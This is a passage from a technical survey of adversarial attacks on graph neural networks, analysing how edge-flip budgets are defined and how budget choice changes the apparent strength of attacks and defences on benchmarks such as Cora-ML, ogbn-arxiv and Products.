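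Degree is therefore only part of what makes a graph easy to attack. Links in the Wikipedia graphs mostly join nodes of different classes, and the features and classes differ too. The targets also included low-degree nodes, so a graph's average degree is a poor guide to some of them. A 5% budget makes up for Squirrel's density by allowing 22 times as many flips per node as on Cora, even though one flip per target already did more damage on Squirrel.

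### How many nodes share the budget

The formula divides the flips among all N nodes, but many experiments measure accuracy on only some of them. If the test nodes are a fraction t of all nodes and the budget is still εm, the attacker has εd̄/(2t) flips per test node.

Geisler and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv under these conditions. Its test set contains 29% of the nodes, so a 5% budget allowed about 1.2 flips per target, compared with 0.34 if every node had been a target. Most nodes were targets on the smaller citation networks, so the same percentage gave the attacker on ogbn-arxiv an advantage unrelated to the graph's size or density.

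Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid most of this effect by computing the percentage from the edges that touch at least one target. If the targets are a random fraction t of the nodes, an edge misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − t)². The budget is then roughly

Δ = εm(1 − (1 − t)²) = εmt(2 − t),

which comes to εd̄(2 − t)/2 flips per target. This number only varies from εd̄/2, when every node is a target, to nearly εd̄, when there are few targets. For a single target of degree d, the budget is exactly εd, the usual form for a local attack.

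The same percentage can allow very different attacks under the two definitions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use 10% of the nodes as test nodes, which gives 281 targets on the largest component of Cora-ML. On that graph, 5% of all edges is 399 flips, or 1.4 per target, while 5% under their definition is about 76 flips, or 0.27 per target.

The number of flips per target is still only an average, because a global attacker can choose where to place them. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) first attacked nodes one at a time and found that most needed a few false links before the prediction changed. They then built a global attack that concentrates on nodes with few links and uncertain predictions. On Cora, they used a budget of 5%, which by their edge count was one flip for every ten nodes. The attack reduced the accuracy of a GCN from 82.0%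 to 66.3%, while random flips reduced it only to 81.2%.

An attacker who concentrates the budget on a few nodes can greatly change their neighbourhoods, even when the percentage for the whole graph is small. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) introduced a global attack that also limits the changes at each node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested a limit of this kind, which prevents the attacker from raising any node's degree by more than a set fraction. With the same 10% budget on Cora-ML, their attack left a GCN with 42.0% accuracy without the limit and 56.1% with it, because the limit ruled out many of the most damaging graphs.

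### More links to add than to remove

A percentage budget counts added and removed edges equally, but a sparse graph has far more possible additions than removals. Cora has 5,069 edges and about 3.66 million pairs of nodes without one, so there are 722 possible additions for every possible removal. The ratio is 61 on Squirrel and about 12,300 on ogbn-arxiv.

An attacker who can only remove edges cannot use a budget above 100% of the edges. Matching Squirrel's flips per node on Cora would take a budget of 111%, which requires adding edges. On PubMed, 0.1% of the node pairs is more than four times the number of edges, so most of those flips would have to be additions.

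The imbalance also affects small budgets. An average node in Cora has about four links to remove and about 2,700 possible partners for a new one. If its neighbours mostly share its class, removing a link takes away some support for the correct prediction, while adding one can introduce evidence for a wrong class. The attacker can also search for the most damaging partner. Zhu and colleagues limit this search to nodes from the class with the second-highest predicted probability for the target. Metattack adds far more links than it removes on Cora-ML, which is consistent with this imbalance.

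Results for attacks that only remove edges are not comparable with results for attacks that also add them, even at the same percentage. When two graphs have the same average degree, the attacker still has more possible partners for each node on the larger graph. The number of flips per node doesn't account for this advantage.

A larger choice also makes the best flips harder to find, so a weak result on a large graph may reflect a poor search.

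### Evidence from graphs with up to 2.4 million nodes

In the best-known large-scale result, Geisler and colleagues attacked Products, a graph of 2.4 million items sold on Amazon. They set the budget to Δ = εm and ran PR-BCD as an evasion attack, computing the flips on an undefended GCN. Changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy from about 75% to below 60%. A model that ignores the edges reaches about 60%, so below that level a model would be more accurate without them.

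On Cora-ML, the attacker needed a budget of a little over 10% to reduce a GCN's accuracy to that of a model without links, which is also about 60% there. The percentage needed on Products was about a fifth of that, but it amounted to more flips per node. Products has an average degree of about 50, so 2% of its edges is half a flip per node. Cora-ML has an average degree of 5.7, so a little over 10% is 0.3 to 0.4 flips per node.

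Geisler and colleagues suspected that larger graphs are more fragile, but left a rigorous study to future work. With a budget of 10% of edges, a GCN lost 22% of its original accuracy on Cora-ML, 38% on Products and 67% on ogbn-arxiv. The losses don't consistently increase with size, since ogbn-arxiv has about a fourteenth as many nodes as Products. Part of the loss on ogbn-arxiv probably comes from its small test set, which let the attacker concentrate the budget. Because the graphs also differ in density and share of test nodes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

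In 2025, Akhondzadeh and colleagues argued that using the same percentage on ogbn-arxiv as on a small graph like Cora-ML is unrealistic. They tested budgets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% with PR-BCD and their own attack, EvA, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most damaging sets of edge flips. EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.5% on the clean graph to 69.2% with a 0.1% budget and 66.9% with a 1% budget. PR-BCD lowered it to 69.8% and 66.3%, respectively.

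Those drops are modest partly because the search was weak. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the targets into groups and attacked one group after another, EvA reduced accuracy to 61.1% with the same 1% budget. Without the split, EvA reduced it only to 63.5%, even with a 10% budget.

With the split, EvA left 51.6% accuracy at a 5% budget, whereas PR-BCD left about 35% in the 2021 experiments of Geisler and colleagues on the same graph. This doesn't show that PR-BCD is stronger, because the budgets and the training and test nodes differed. The 2021 budget was a share of all edges and allowed about 1.2 flips per target, compared with roughly 0.65 under the later definition.

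Few attacks have been tried at this scale, because most need too much time or memory. Of the seven attacks in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, only three finished on ogbn-arxiv within the limit of 120 hours. The strongest made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets with one flip each and 58.7% with five. The single-flip figure is close to the 32.1% on Cora, even though the average degree of ogbn-arxiv is almost four times as high.

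### Is a percentage a sensible default?

Researchers can apply the same percentage to any graph without choosing a new budget each time. A fixed number of edge flips becomes a weaker attack as graphs grow. For example, 250 flips is a serious attack on Cora, but on ogbn-arxiv it changes only 0.02% of the edges.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues object that the same percentage can require very different amounts of effort from the attacker. A budget of 5% is about three million edges on Products and 253 on Cora, which matters to someone who has to pay for each false link or for each account that makes one. They therefore also ran an experiment on ogbn-arxiv in which the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes, as if someone had bought 1,000 accounts on a social network, and tried to mislead the model on 1,500 others. EvA reduced accuracy to 59.3% at a budget of 1% and 53.9% at 5%.

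A percentage budget is better for measuring how much corruption of nodes' neighbourhoods a model can tolerate, while a count of links or accounts is better for estimating what a particular attacker could do. On a single graph with fixed targets, the choice hardly matters, because each budget can be converted into the other. To compare results from different graphs, a reader needs the percentage, the numbers of nodes and edges, and the number of targets that shared the budget.

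## How should the budget be set when a single node is the target?

A budget set as a fixed number of flips shows what an attacker with limited means can do to a node, while one set as a fraction of the node's degree shows how sensitive the model is to false links. The choice can change the conclusions, because one flip is 100% of the degree of a node with one link but only 5% for a node with 20. Well-connected nodes seem unusually robust in experiments with fixed counts, but not in experiments with relative budgets.

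### Why many neighbours dilute a false link

The simplified model from the five-paper example assigns a paper to "theory" if the average score of the paper and its neighbours exceeds 0.5. Suppose that a theory paper and all d of its neighbours score 0.8, and that the attacker adds k links to papers that score 0. The average is then

0.8(d + 1)/(d + 1 + k),

and the prediction is wrong once k reaches 0.6(d + 1).

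| Degree | One flip as share of degree | Average after one false link | False links needed | Needed as share of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.53 | 2 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.64 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.69 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.73 | 7 | 70% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.76 | 13 | 65% |

The number of false links needed grows roughly in proportion to the target's degree. Relative to degree, the number is higher for low-degree targets because the target paper's own score also counts in the average and the attacker can only add whole links.

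With a fixed budget of five flips, the attacker can mislead the model about every paper with up to seven links and none with eight or more. With a budget of 100% of each paper's degree, the attacker succeeds at every degree in the table except degree 1. The scores and the model are the same in both cases, so the apparent difference between well-connected and poorly connected papers comes only from the budget rule.

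The result also depends on how clear the original prediction is. If the clean average is s instead of 0.8, the attacker needs at least (2s − 1)(d + 1) false links. For a paper with 83 links, the attacker needs 51 false links if s is 0.8, but only one if s is 0.505.

A real GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. The weight of neighbour u in the average at node v is 1/√((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)), where dᵤ and dᵥ are the numbers of links each node has. If the attacker links a target that has 20 links to a node that previously had one, the false neighbour has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for a genuine neighbour with 20 links. Dilution still occurs, but a well-chosen false link can outweigh two genuine ones.

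Attackers can also delete links. Deleting five links isolates a node that has only five, but a node with 20 links still has three quarters of its neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks mostly add links, but that deletions matter much more in local attacks than in global ones.

### Experiments with budgets relative to degree

Mujkanovic and colleagues set each target node's budget as a percentage of its degree, which they considered the fair way to treat nodes of low and high degree. At the largest budget, 200% of the degree, the attacker had two flips at a node with one link and 40 at a node with 20. For each of five random splits of the data, they drew a new set of 120 targets from six degree groups. Nodes in the lowest group had one link, and those in the highest had 15 to 25.

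The strongest result from several attacks, including Nettack and a brute-force search, was kept for each budget. The number of flips needed to mislead the model was usually proportional to the target's degree. For instance, at a budget of 100% of the target's degree, the attacks succeeded as often on nodes with one link, using one flip, as on nodes with five links, using five flips.

Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that an attack's success is independent of the target's degree if and only if the budget is relative. The "only if" part holds because, if success rises with the fraction of links changed, an attack with a fixed number of changes must succeed less often at nodes with more links.

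The evidence comes from two small citation networks and averages over many models and attacks, so an individual model could behave differently. The comparison is most informative at a budget of around 100%. Much smaller budgets may not allow even one flip at a low-degree node, and at 200% the attacks succeeded on nearly all the targets.

Geisler and colleagues also set the budget relative to degree. They attacked 40 nodes, made up of the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest model confidence, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. The table shows how often PR-BCD changed the prediction of an undefended GCN in the evasion setting.

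| Graph | 10% of degree | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 29% | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Citeseer | 13% | 42% | 66% | 85% |
| ogbn-arxiv | not reported | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Products | 88% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Fewest links a target can have | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row reflects their minimum budget of one flip. The 25% result excludes nodes with fewer than four links. The average degree in Citeseer is about 3.5, so this leaves out many of its nodes, including those that a single false link affects most.

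The success rate can fall as the budget grows. Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, on Papers 100M, a citation network with 111 million nodes. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of targets at a budget of 25%, but on only 87.5% at a budget of 50%. A perfect attack on the same nodes could not do worse with a larger budget. However, the targets differed between the two budgets, and the gap is only two nodes out of 40, so either the change of targets or an imperfect search could explain it.

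The table also shows that a relative budget does not make results on different graphs comparable. A budget of 25% misled the GCN on 38% of the targets in Cora-ML and 92% in ogbn-arxiv. In the averaging model, equal percentages have similar effects only if the clean predictions are about equally clear and the false neighbours are about equally damaging. An attacker on a larger graph has more nodes to choose from, which may partly explain the gap.

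The same reasoning applies when an attacker wants to mislead a model about several nodes at once. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) considers attacks that inject new nodes to hide a group of fraudsters, and argues that the budget should be proportional to the group's overall degree. The number of injected nodes grows with the number of the group's direct neighbours, up to a cap. A second limit keeps the average degree of the injected nodes below a set level relative to the rest of the graph. The constants in these rules differ between datasets, so a reader cannot judge how strong an attack was from the formula alone.

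### The 2026 benchmark with one to five flips

In their benchmark of seven attacks on six graphs, Ngo and colleagues instead gave each attack a fixed budget of one to five flips per target, whatever the target's degree.

They chose 50 targets for each trained model from the test nodes it classified correctly:

- the ten with the highest degree
- the ten with the lowest degree
- the ten with the highest margin
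- the ten with the lowest margin
- ten random nodes

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a low margin means the prediction was nearly wrong before the attack. On every graph except ogbn-arxiv, the planned design had five random data splits and three training runs per split, which gives 750 attacks on individual targets for each combination of attack, model and budget.

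In the poisoning tests on the smaller citation networks, nodes in the highest-degree group were misclassified 5% to 28% of the time, averaged over four undefended models. Nodes with low degrees or low margins were much more vulnerable.

Ngo and colleagues infer from this that high-degree nodes are inherently more robust. They suggest that future defences might protect low-degree nodes first, and question whether current attacks would work on real networks, where average degrees are often much higher than in Cora.

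### Are well-connected nodes inherently robust?

These nodes are robust if robustness means the smallest number of edge changes that makes the model misclassify a node, as *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* defines it. But the low attack success rates in the benchmark do not show that these nodes resist the same proportional change better than others do.

The benchmark's fixed budgets are far smaller relative to degree for high-degree nodes. Five flips are 500% of the degree of a node with one link, but 10% for a node with 50. A 100% budget for the second node would be 50 flips, ten times the benchmark's maximum. In the averaging model, five false links change the prediction for a paper with 50 links only if its clean average is below about 0.55. Dilution alone would therefore produce a low success rate if most well-connected nodes had clear predictions.

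Mujkanovic and colleagues provide the best available test of whether well-connected nodes have protection beyond dilution, because they gave nodes of different degrees the same relative budget. If such protection existed, attacks should have succeeded less often on well-connected nodes, but they found no such difference for nodes with up to 25 links.

Geisler and colleagues found a similar pattern. With a budget of 10% of the target's degree, their attack succeeded on 29% of targets in Cora-ML and 13% in Citeseer, where all targets in both datasets had at least ten links. Those rates are close to the 5% to 28% in the benchmark, where five flips would also be 10% of the degree for a node with 50 links. At a budget of 100%, the rates rose to 96% and 85%, although those targets could include nodes with fewer links. The comparison with the benchmark is rough because one experiment used evasion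 and the other poisoning, and the targets differed.

Having many neighbours could still protect a node in a way other than dilution. An average over 50 neighbours depends less on chance than an average over two, so a well-connected node may be less likely to start with a narrow lead. The equal success rates in the 2022 experiments suggest that this effect is small at moderate degrees, but they don't rule it out for the most connected nodes in a graph, which can have far more than 25 links. Testing this would require attacking the benchmark's highest-degree targets with budgets that grow with their degree.

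A high degree doesn't guarantee protection even against a single edge flip. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD succeeded on 70% of the targets in Squirrel, or about 35 of 50, although the average degree there is about 83. Even if it succeeded on all ten of the lowest-degree targets, it also succeeded on about 25 others.

A narrow lead for the correct class could explain this, since most neighbours in Squirrel belong to other classes and may give it little support. One false link would then be enough to change the averaging model's prediction, as in the example with a clean average of 0.505. The unequal weights in a GCN could add to the effect if the attacker connects the target to a node with few links. The benchmark does not test either explanation directly, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that well-connected nodes are safe.

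The global attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues caused errors at about the same rate in all degree groups, at every budget. This is puzzling, because an attacker with one shared budget should prefer low-degree nodes if they take fewer flips to mislead. One possible reason is that a flip in a global attack can affect several targets at once, so its value does not depend only on the degree of the nodes it joins. The search may also have missed combinations that needed fewer flips.

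### How the choice of targets changes the average

A local attack's reported success rate is an average over the chosen targets, so it depends on how many of them are easy to attack. Many earlier experiments used the 2018 Nettack paper's rule, which selects 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest classification margin, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues object that this can leave high-degree nodes underrepresented.

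The effect is easy to see with invented success rates for a fixed budget.

| Group | Success rate | Targets in the older rule | Targets in the 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest margin | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest margin | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 45% | 20 | 10 |
| Highest degree | 15% | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest degree | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| **Average over all targets** | | **50%** | **44%** |

The attack, the model and the budget are identical, but the average falls by six percentage points. The ten highest-degree targets cause the drop in this example, since the average over the benchmark's other 40 targets would be 51%.

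Ngo and colleagues measured larger drops. With one flip against a GCN on Cora, PR-BCD misled the model on 32.1% of the targets when the selection included degree, 10.9 points less than when it did not. On PubMed, the rates for six of the seven attacks fell by 22 to 24 points. In a few cases at other budgets, including degree slightly raised the success rate.

They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree make attacks look stronger and GNNs more fragile than they are. That claim is too general, because neither way of selecting targets represents a typical node. The ten highest-degree targets make up 20% of the benchmark's sample but only 0.4% of the nodes in Cora. The older rule similarly overrepresents low-margin nodes, which make up a quarter of its targets. In either design, the random targets give the best estimate of the success rate on an average node, although ten or 20 per run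 is a small sample.

The size of the drop also depends on the fixed budget. If success under a relative budget doesn't depend on degree, adding well-connected targets to the sample should hardly change the average. To compare two local attacks, a reader therefore needs to know how the experimenters chose the targets and whether the budget grew with degree.

### Which budget answers which question?

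As in global attacks, a fixed count is the better choice when each link uses up some of the attacker's resources. An attacker with the resources for five fake connections can make five whether the target has two links or 200. For a platform that wants to know which accounts such an attacker could get misclassified, the low success rates at high-degree nodes are a real finding, whatever their cause. Ngo and colleagues' advice to protect low-degree nodes first also makes sense in this setting, at least on graphs like Cora.

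A relative budget is better for measuring how sensitive a model is per link, because it separates the effect of the model from differences in how many neighbours nodes have. If a defence raises accuracy in every degree group at a budget of 50% of the degree, its benefit is not confined to well-connected nodes. But the same percentage can require very different amounts of work from the attacker. At 50%, the attacker can make one flip at a node with two links and 100 flips at a node with 200, and 100 flips may be far more than anyone could make in practice.

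Experimenters can avoid choosing between a fixed budget and one proportional to degree by reporting the success rate for each whole number of flips, separately for each degree group. A reader could then compare all the groups at five flips, or use a budget of 100% of each node's degree by comparing one flip at degree 1, five flips at degree 5 and 20 flips at degree 20. The same nodes would appear at every budget, and a single run of a greedy attack at the largest budget would give the results for all the smaller ones.

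## Can the size of the budget change which attack or defence looks best?

Changing only the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks or two defences. On Cora-ML, a greedy attack lowers a GCN's accuracy more than PR-BCD does with a budget of 10% of the edges, but less with 50%. On Products, one defence is almost ten percentage points less accurate than an undefended GCN before any attack, but ten points more accurate at a budget of 5%. Attack rankings can change because the algorithms use their flips in different ways, and defence rankings can change because many defences lose some accuracy on the clean graph.

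### How attacks use up a budget

A greedy attack makes one flip at a time, so the first 80 flips of a 400-flip run are the same flips it would make with a budget of 80. However, it can't undo early flips, even if later ones make them useless. The fast gradient attack (FGA), as Mujkanovic and colleagues ran it for global evasion, is even cruder because it computes the gradient only once, on the clean graph, and makes the Δ highest-ranked flips together.

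Projected gradient attacks such as PR-BCD choose all their flips together for one budget. Suppose three candidate flips have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after a gradient step. They add up to 1.8, so a budget of two leaves them unchanged. With a budget of one, the algorithm subtracts about 0.27 from each, leaving 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. The search then continues from different values, so the flips it chooses at a small budget may not be among those it would choose at a large one. The attack has to be rerun for each budget, but it can drop a flip that looked good early on. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a poisoning attack this way, Meta-PGD, and found that it was often stronger than the greedy Metattack.

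Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with a greedy version, GR-BCD, which spreads its flips evenly over 500 steps. They attacked a GCN and their own defence, the Soft Median, which gives less weight to neighbours whose numbers lie far from the median of the neighbourhood. The defence also uses GDC, a preprocessing step that replaces each node's links with weighted links to nodes that random walks from it often reach. The table shows adversarial accuracy on Cora-ML, with each attack computed directly on the model being tested.

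| Budget (% of edges) | GCN, greedy | GCN, PR-BCD | Soft Median, greedy | Soft Median, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| 5% | 69.9% | 70.4% | 77.3% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 30.9% | 64.8% | 56.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% | 14.1% | 60.3% | 52.3% |

Against the GCN, the greedy attack is slightly stronger at budgets up to 25%, and PR-BCD is stronger from 50%. Several of these gaps are within the reported error, but those at 10% and 50% are not. Against the Soft Median, PR-BCD is stronger at every budget. An experimenter who tested both attacks on a GCN at a 10% budget would choose the greedy one and then overestimate the Soft Median's accuracy by about six points.

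Geisler and colleagues suggest that for a plain GCN, the gradient on the clean edges already predicts very well which flips will do damage, so a greedy attack makes few choices that need correcting later. Greedy search also did well in the local experiments of Mujkanovic and colleagues, where testing every possible flip at each step was the most effective attack and PGD rarely beat it. In their global evasion experiments, which involved combining hundreds of flips, PGD was clearly stronger.

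### Flips wasted on nodes that are already wrong

The nodes that a global attack targets with its flips depend on the loss it maximises. This is usually cross-entropy, which for one node is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. Lowering the correct class's score raises this loss at a rate of 1 − p, so the loss rises fastest at nodes that the model already gets badly wrong, where further damage does not reduce accuracy.

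Geisler and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy averages the loss over correctly classified nodes only. The tanh margin is tanh(z′ − z), where z is the model's raw score for the correct class and z′ is the highest score of any other class. It is steepest where the two scores are equal and almost flat where one is much higher than the other. The researchers also examined the Carlini-Wagner loss, a common choice in attacks on images, which gives misclassified nodes no weight and all other nodes equal weight.

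The table gives the slope of each loss for a node with two possible classes. A larger number means that the loss steers the attack more strongly towards using flips on that node.

| Lead of the correct class (z − z′) | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (confidently right) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (narrowly right) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.79 |
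| −0.5 (narrowly wrong) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −3 (confidently wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges and recorded the margins of the nodes under attack. With cross-entropy, the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model had misclassified beforehand. With the tanh margin, it concentrated on nodes near the decision boundary. In a separate comparison on PubMed, a greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy twice as much with masked cross-entropy as with plain cross-entropy.

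Masked cross-entropy hardly helped projected gradient attacks, however. Once a node is misclassified, the loss has zero gradient for that node, but the algorithm keeps subtracting the same amount from every flip's value to stay within the budget. The flips that caused the misclassification weaken until the prediction is correct again, and the node can then alternate between being classified correctly and incorrectly. The tanh margin avoids this because its gradient still pushes a narrowly misclassified node further into the wrong class.

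The effect of the loss also depends on the budget. The next table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML under a projected gradient attack with three losses. Without an attack, the accuracy is 82.7%.

| Budget | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin | Drop with tanh margin ÷ drop with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 1.7 |
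| 10% | 72.0% | 73.6% | 66.2% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 53.7% | 1.4 |

Masked cross-entropy beats plain cross-entropy at budgets of 1% and 5% but loses to it at 10% and 25%. The tanh margin loss is best at all four. As the budget grows, its lead over plain cross-entropy rises from 1.8 to 8.1 points, but the ratio of the two accuracy drops falls from about 2.5 to 1.4. So a claim that a new loss "doubles the strength" of an attack should state the budget.

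In the 1% row, the budget is about 80 flips. The test set has roughly 2,500 nodes, so the GCN lost about 30 correct predictions when the attack used cross-entropy and about 75 when it used the tanh margin. The tanh margin result is nearly one error per flip, which is plausible because Geisler and colleagues found that a single flip was always enough to cause an error for the 23% of nodes with the narrowest margins.

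At larger budgets, the attacker runs out of nodes that are easy to get misclassified. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that gives more weight to confidently classified nodes became more effective than the tanh margin loss once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. Geisler and colleagues suspect that an attacker with many edge flips does better by starting with the hardest nodes. The switch comes early on this graph because the budget is a share of all edges, but only 29% of the nodes are targets.

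Even the tanh margin loses its advantage at larger budgets when the flips are transferred to the Soft Median. It is stronger at 1%, but cross-entropy is stronger from 5% on, and at 25% cross-entropy leaves 68.4% accuracy compared with 71.6% for the tanh margin. One possible reason is that the Soft Median may correctly classify some nodes that the GCN misclassifies, so flips wasted on the GCN could still lower the Soft Median's accuracy.

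### Reversals between one flip and five

The local benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives the clearest example of the leading attack changing with the budget. Its evasion tests on three homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class, and four undefended models give 12 cases at each budget. With one flip per target, PR-BCD had the highest misclassification rate in four of the 12 cases, more than any other attack. With two to five flips, Nettack had the highest rate in 36 of 48 cases.

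Increasing the budget never changed the order of PR-BCD and Nettack against a GCN. PR-BCD beat Nettack at all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer. On PubMed, Nettack was already ahead at one flip, by 33.7% to 29.6%, and stayed ahead. PR-BCD led at one flip in only two other cases, both against other models, and it lost the lead in both as the budget grew. Ngo and colleagues computed PR-BCD's flips on a GCN, and they found the attack less effective against models that differ from a GCN.

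The lead at one flip was also narrow, since other attacks came first in eight of the 12 cases. Even the naive baseline came first in two of those eight, on PubMed and Citeseer, when the victim was PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

A similar change appears on ogbn-arxiv, where only three attacks finished. SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target, led at every budget, but the second-best attack against GraphSAGE, another common GNN, depended on the budget.

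| Flips per target | SGA | PR-BCD | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.7% | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 28.0% | 34.7% |

These are misclassification rates in the evasion setting. The baseline's standard deviations are between 7 and 10 points, so a single row isn't enough to rank the last two columns, but SGA's lead is far larger than this variation.

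Changing the budget can also reverse a comparison between types of graph. With undefended models, the average success rate at one flip was six points higher on the heterophilic Wikipedia graphs, whose links mostly join different classes, than on the homophilic citation networks. At five flips, it was five points lower. The four extra flips added 13 points on the heterophilic graphs and 24 on the homophilic ones. With defended models, the homophilic graphs had the higher average both at one flip (20.1% compared with 16.1%) and at five (40.8% compared with 23.3%).

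Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first flip has a greater impact on heterophilic graphs. That is probably true, but averages over attacks are a poor way to measure it, because they mix a model's weakness with the failures of particular attacks. Nettack, for example, had an average rank of 5.48 out of seven on the heterophilic graphs, compared with 1.64 on the homophilic ones. With one flip, the strongest attack on a GCN in each case succeeded on 62% to 70% of targets in the heterophilic graphs and 32% to 36% in the citation networks. That is a gap of about 30 points, instead of the six given by the averages. To tell whether the gap really closes by five flips, we would need to compare the strongest attacks at that budget too.

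### Does a better attack gain more at large budgets?

Unlike greedy and gradient methods, EvA, the evolutionary attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps a population of complete lists of up to Δ flips. It scores each list by the model's accuracy on the resulting graph. Because it needs no substitute loss, its score doesn't favour attacking nodes that the model already misclassifies. When EvA alters a list at random, each new flip must also touch at least one target that the model still classifies correctly.

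Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how much these two choices contribute on Cora-ML. The table shows the accuracy after versions of the attack that use one or both choices.

| Budget | Targeted changes, cross-entropy score | Accuracy score, untargeted changes | Both (EvA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.5% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 69.4% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 72.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 68.8% | 48.3% | 42.0% |
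| 15% | 65.3% | 44.4% | 37.7% |

At a 1% budget, the targeted changes seem to add little, lowering accuracy by only another 0.3 points. At 10%, they lower it by another 6.3 points. This makes sense because many targets are already misclassified after a large attack, so a random change is more likely to fall on one of them. Scoring by accuracy helps at every budget, and its benefit also grows, from under 4 points to almost 28.

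EvA's lead over PR-BCD doesn't grow in the same way. On a graph of computer products sold on Amazon, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 77.3% with a 1% budget and EvA reduced it to 72.9%, a gap of 4.3 points. With a 10% budget, they reduced it to 62.0% and 60.1%, but EvA's results varied by 3.7 points, so it is unclear whether EvA was still ahead.

A likely reason is that longer lists are harder to search. On ogbn-arxiv, attacking the targets in smaller groups lowered accuracy by a further 6 points at a 1% budget and 16 points at a 10% budget.

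For single targets, PR-BCD did better than EvA with a budget of one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain this by PR-BCD's reliance on gradients. A gradient estimates the effect of each flip alone, but when the budget allows more than one, two flips that each lower the loss can raise it together. EvA does worse at one flip because its random search can miss the best flip, which trying every possible flip would find.

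### Defences that overtake at larger budgets

Many defences are less accurate than an ordinary GNN when there is no attack, because discounting unusual neighbours also discards useful information. Such a defence looks better only if the budget is large enough for its protection to outweigh that loss.

The results on the Products dataset show this most clearly. Geisler and colleagues tested the Soft Median in two forms, one with GDC and one built into the large-graph model PPRGo. They computed the edge flips on an undefended GCN, then applied the same flips to each model. DICE, the weakest attack in the table, removes random links within a class and adds random links between classes.

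| Model | No attack | DICE, 5% | Greedy, 5% | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.1% | 71.7% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 65.6% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| PPRGo | 75.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| Soft Median with PPRGo | 74.9% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 69.5% |

The Soft Median with GDC is 9.5 points less accurate than the GCN on clean data, but 10.4 points more accurate under PR-BCD at a 5% budget. Geisler and colleagues report that it outperforms most baselines above a budget of 1%. They call the loss of clean accuracy small, which understates a 9.5-point gap. Part of the loss arises because they had to shrink the model to fit it into memory, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the Soft Median itself.

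The undefended PPRGo beats the Soft Median with GDC in every column. The Soft Median improves on PPRGo only when the two are combined, and the combination scores 0.8 points lower than PPRGo alone on the clean graph but 2.0 points higher under PR-BCD with a 5% budget.

The budget at which one model overtakes another also depends on how effective the attack is. At a 5% budget, the GCN is still eight points ahead of the Soft Median with GDC under DICE, but two points behind it under the greedy attack. A weak attack can therefore raise the budget at which the ranking changes, or prevent a change at any of the budgets tested.

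On Cora-ML, a GCN that uses GDC alone beats the same model with the Soft Median added by 1.8 points on the clean graph and by 0.3 under PR-BCD at a 1% budget. The Soft Median model leads by 2.4 points at 5% and by 12.3 at 100%. Both attacks were computed directly on the models, so this change in ranking is better evidence that the defence helps than the results on Products, where the flips were transferred.

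Edge flips transferred from another model can also make a defence overtake an undefended model as the budget grows, even though a stronger test would remove that lead. On Citeseer, SVD-GCN's accuracy starts seven points below a GCN's, matches it under PR-BCD at a 5% budget, and is 3.6 points higher at 10%. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN directly on Cora-ML, its accuracy was below 24% at a budget of only 2%.

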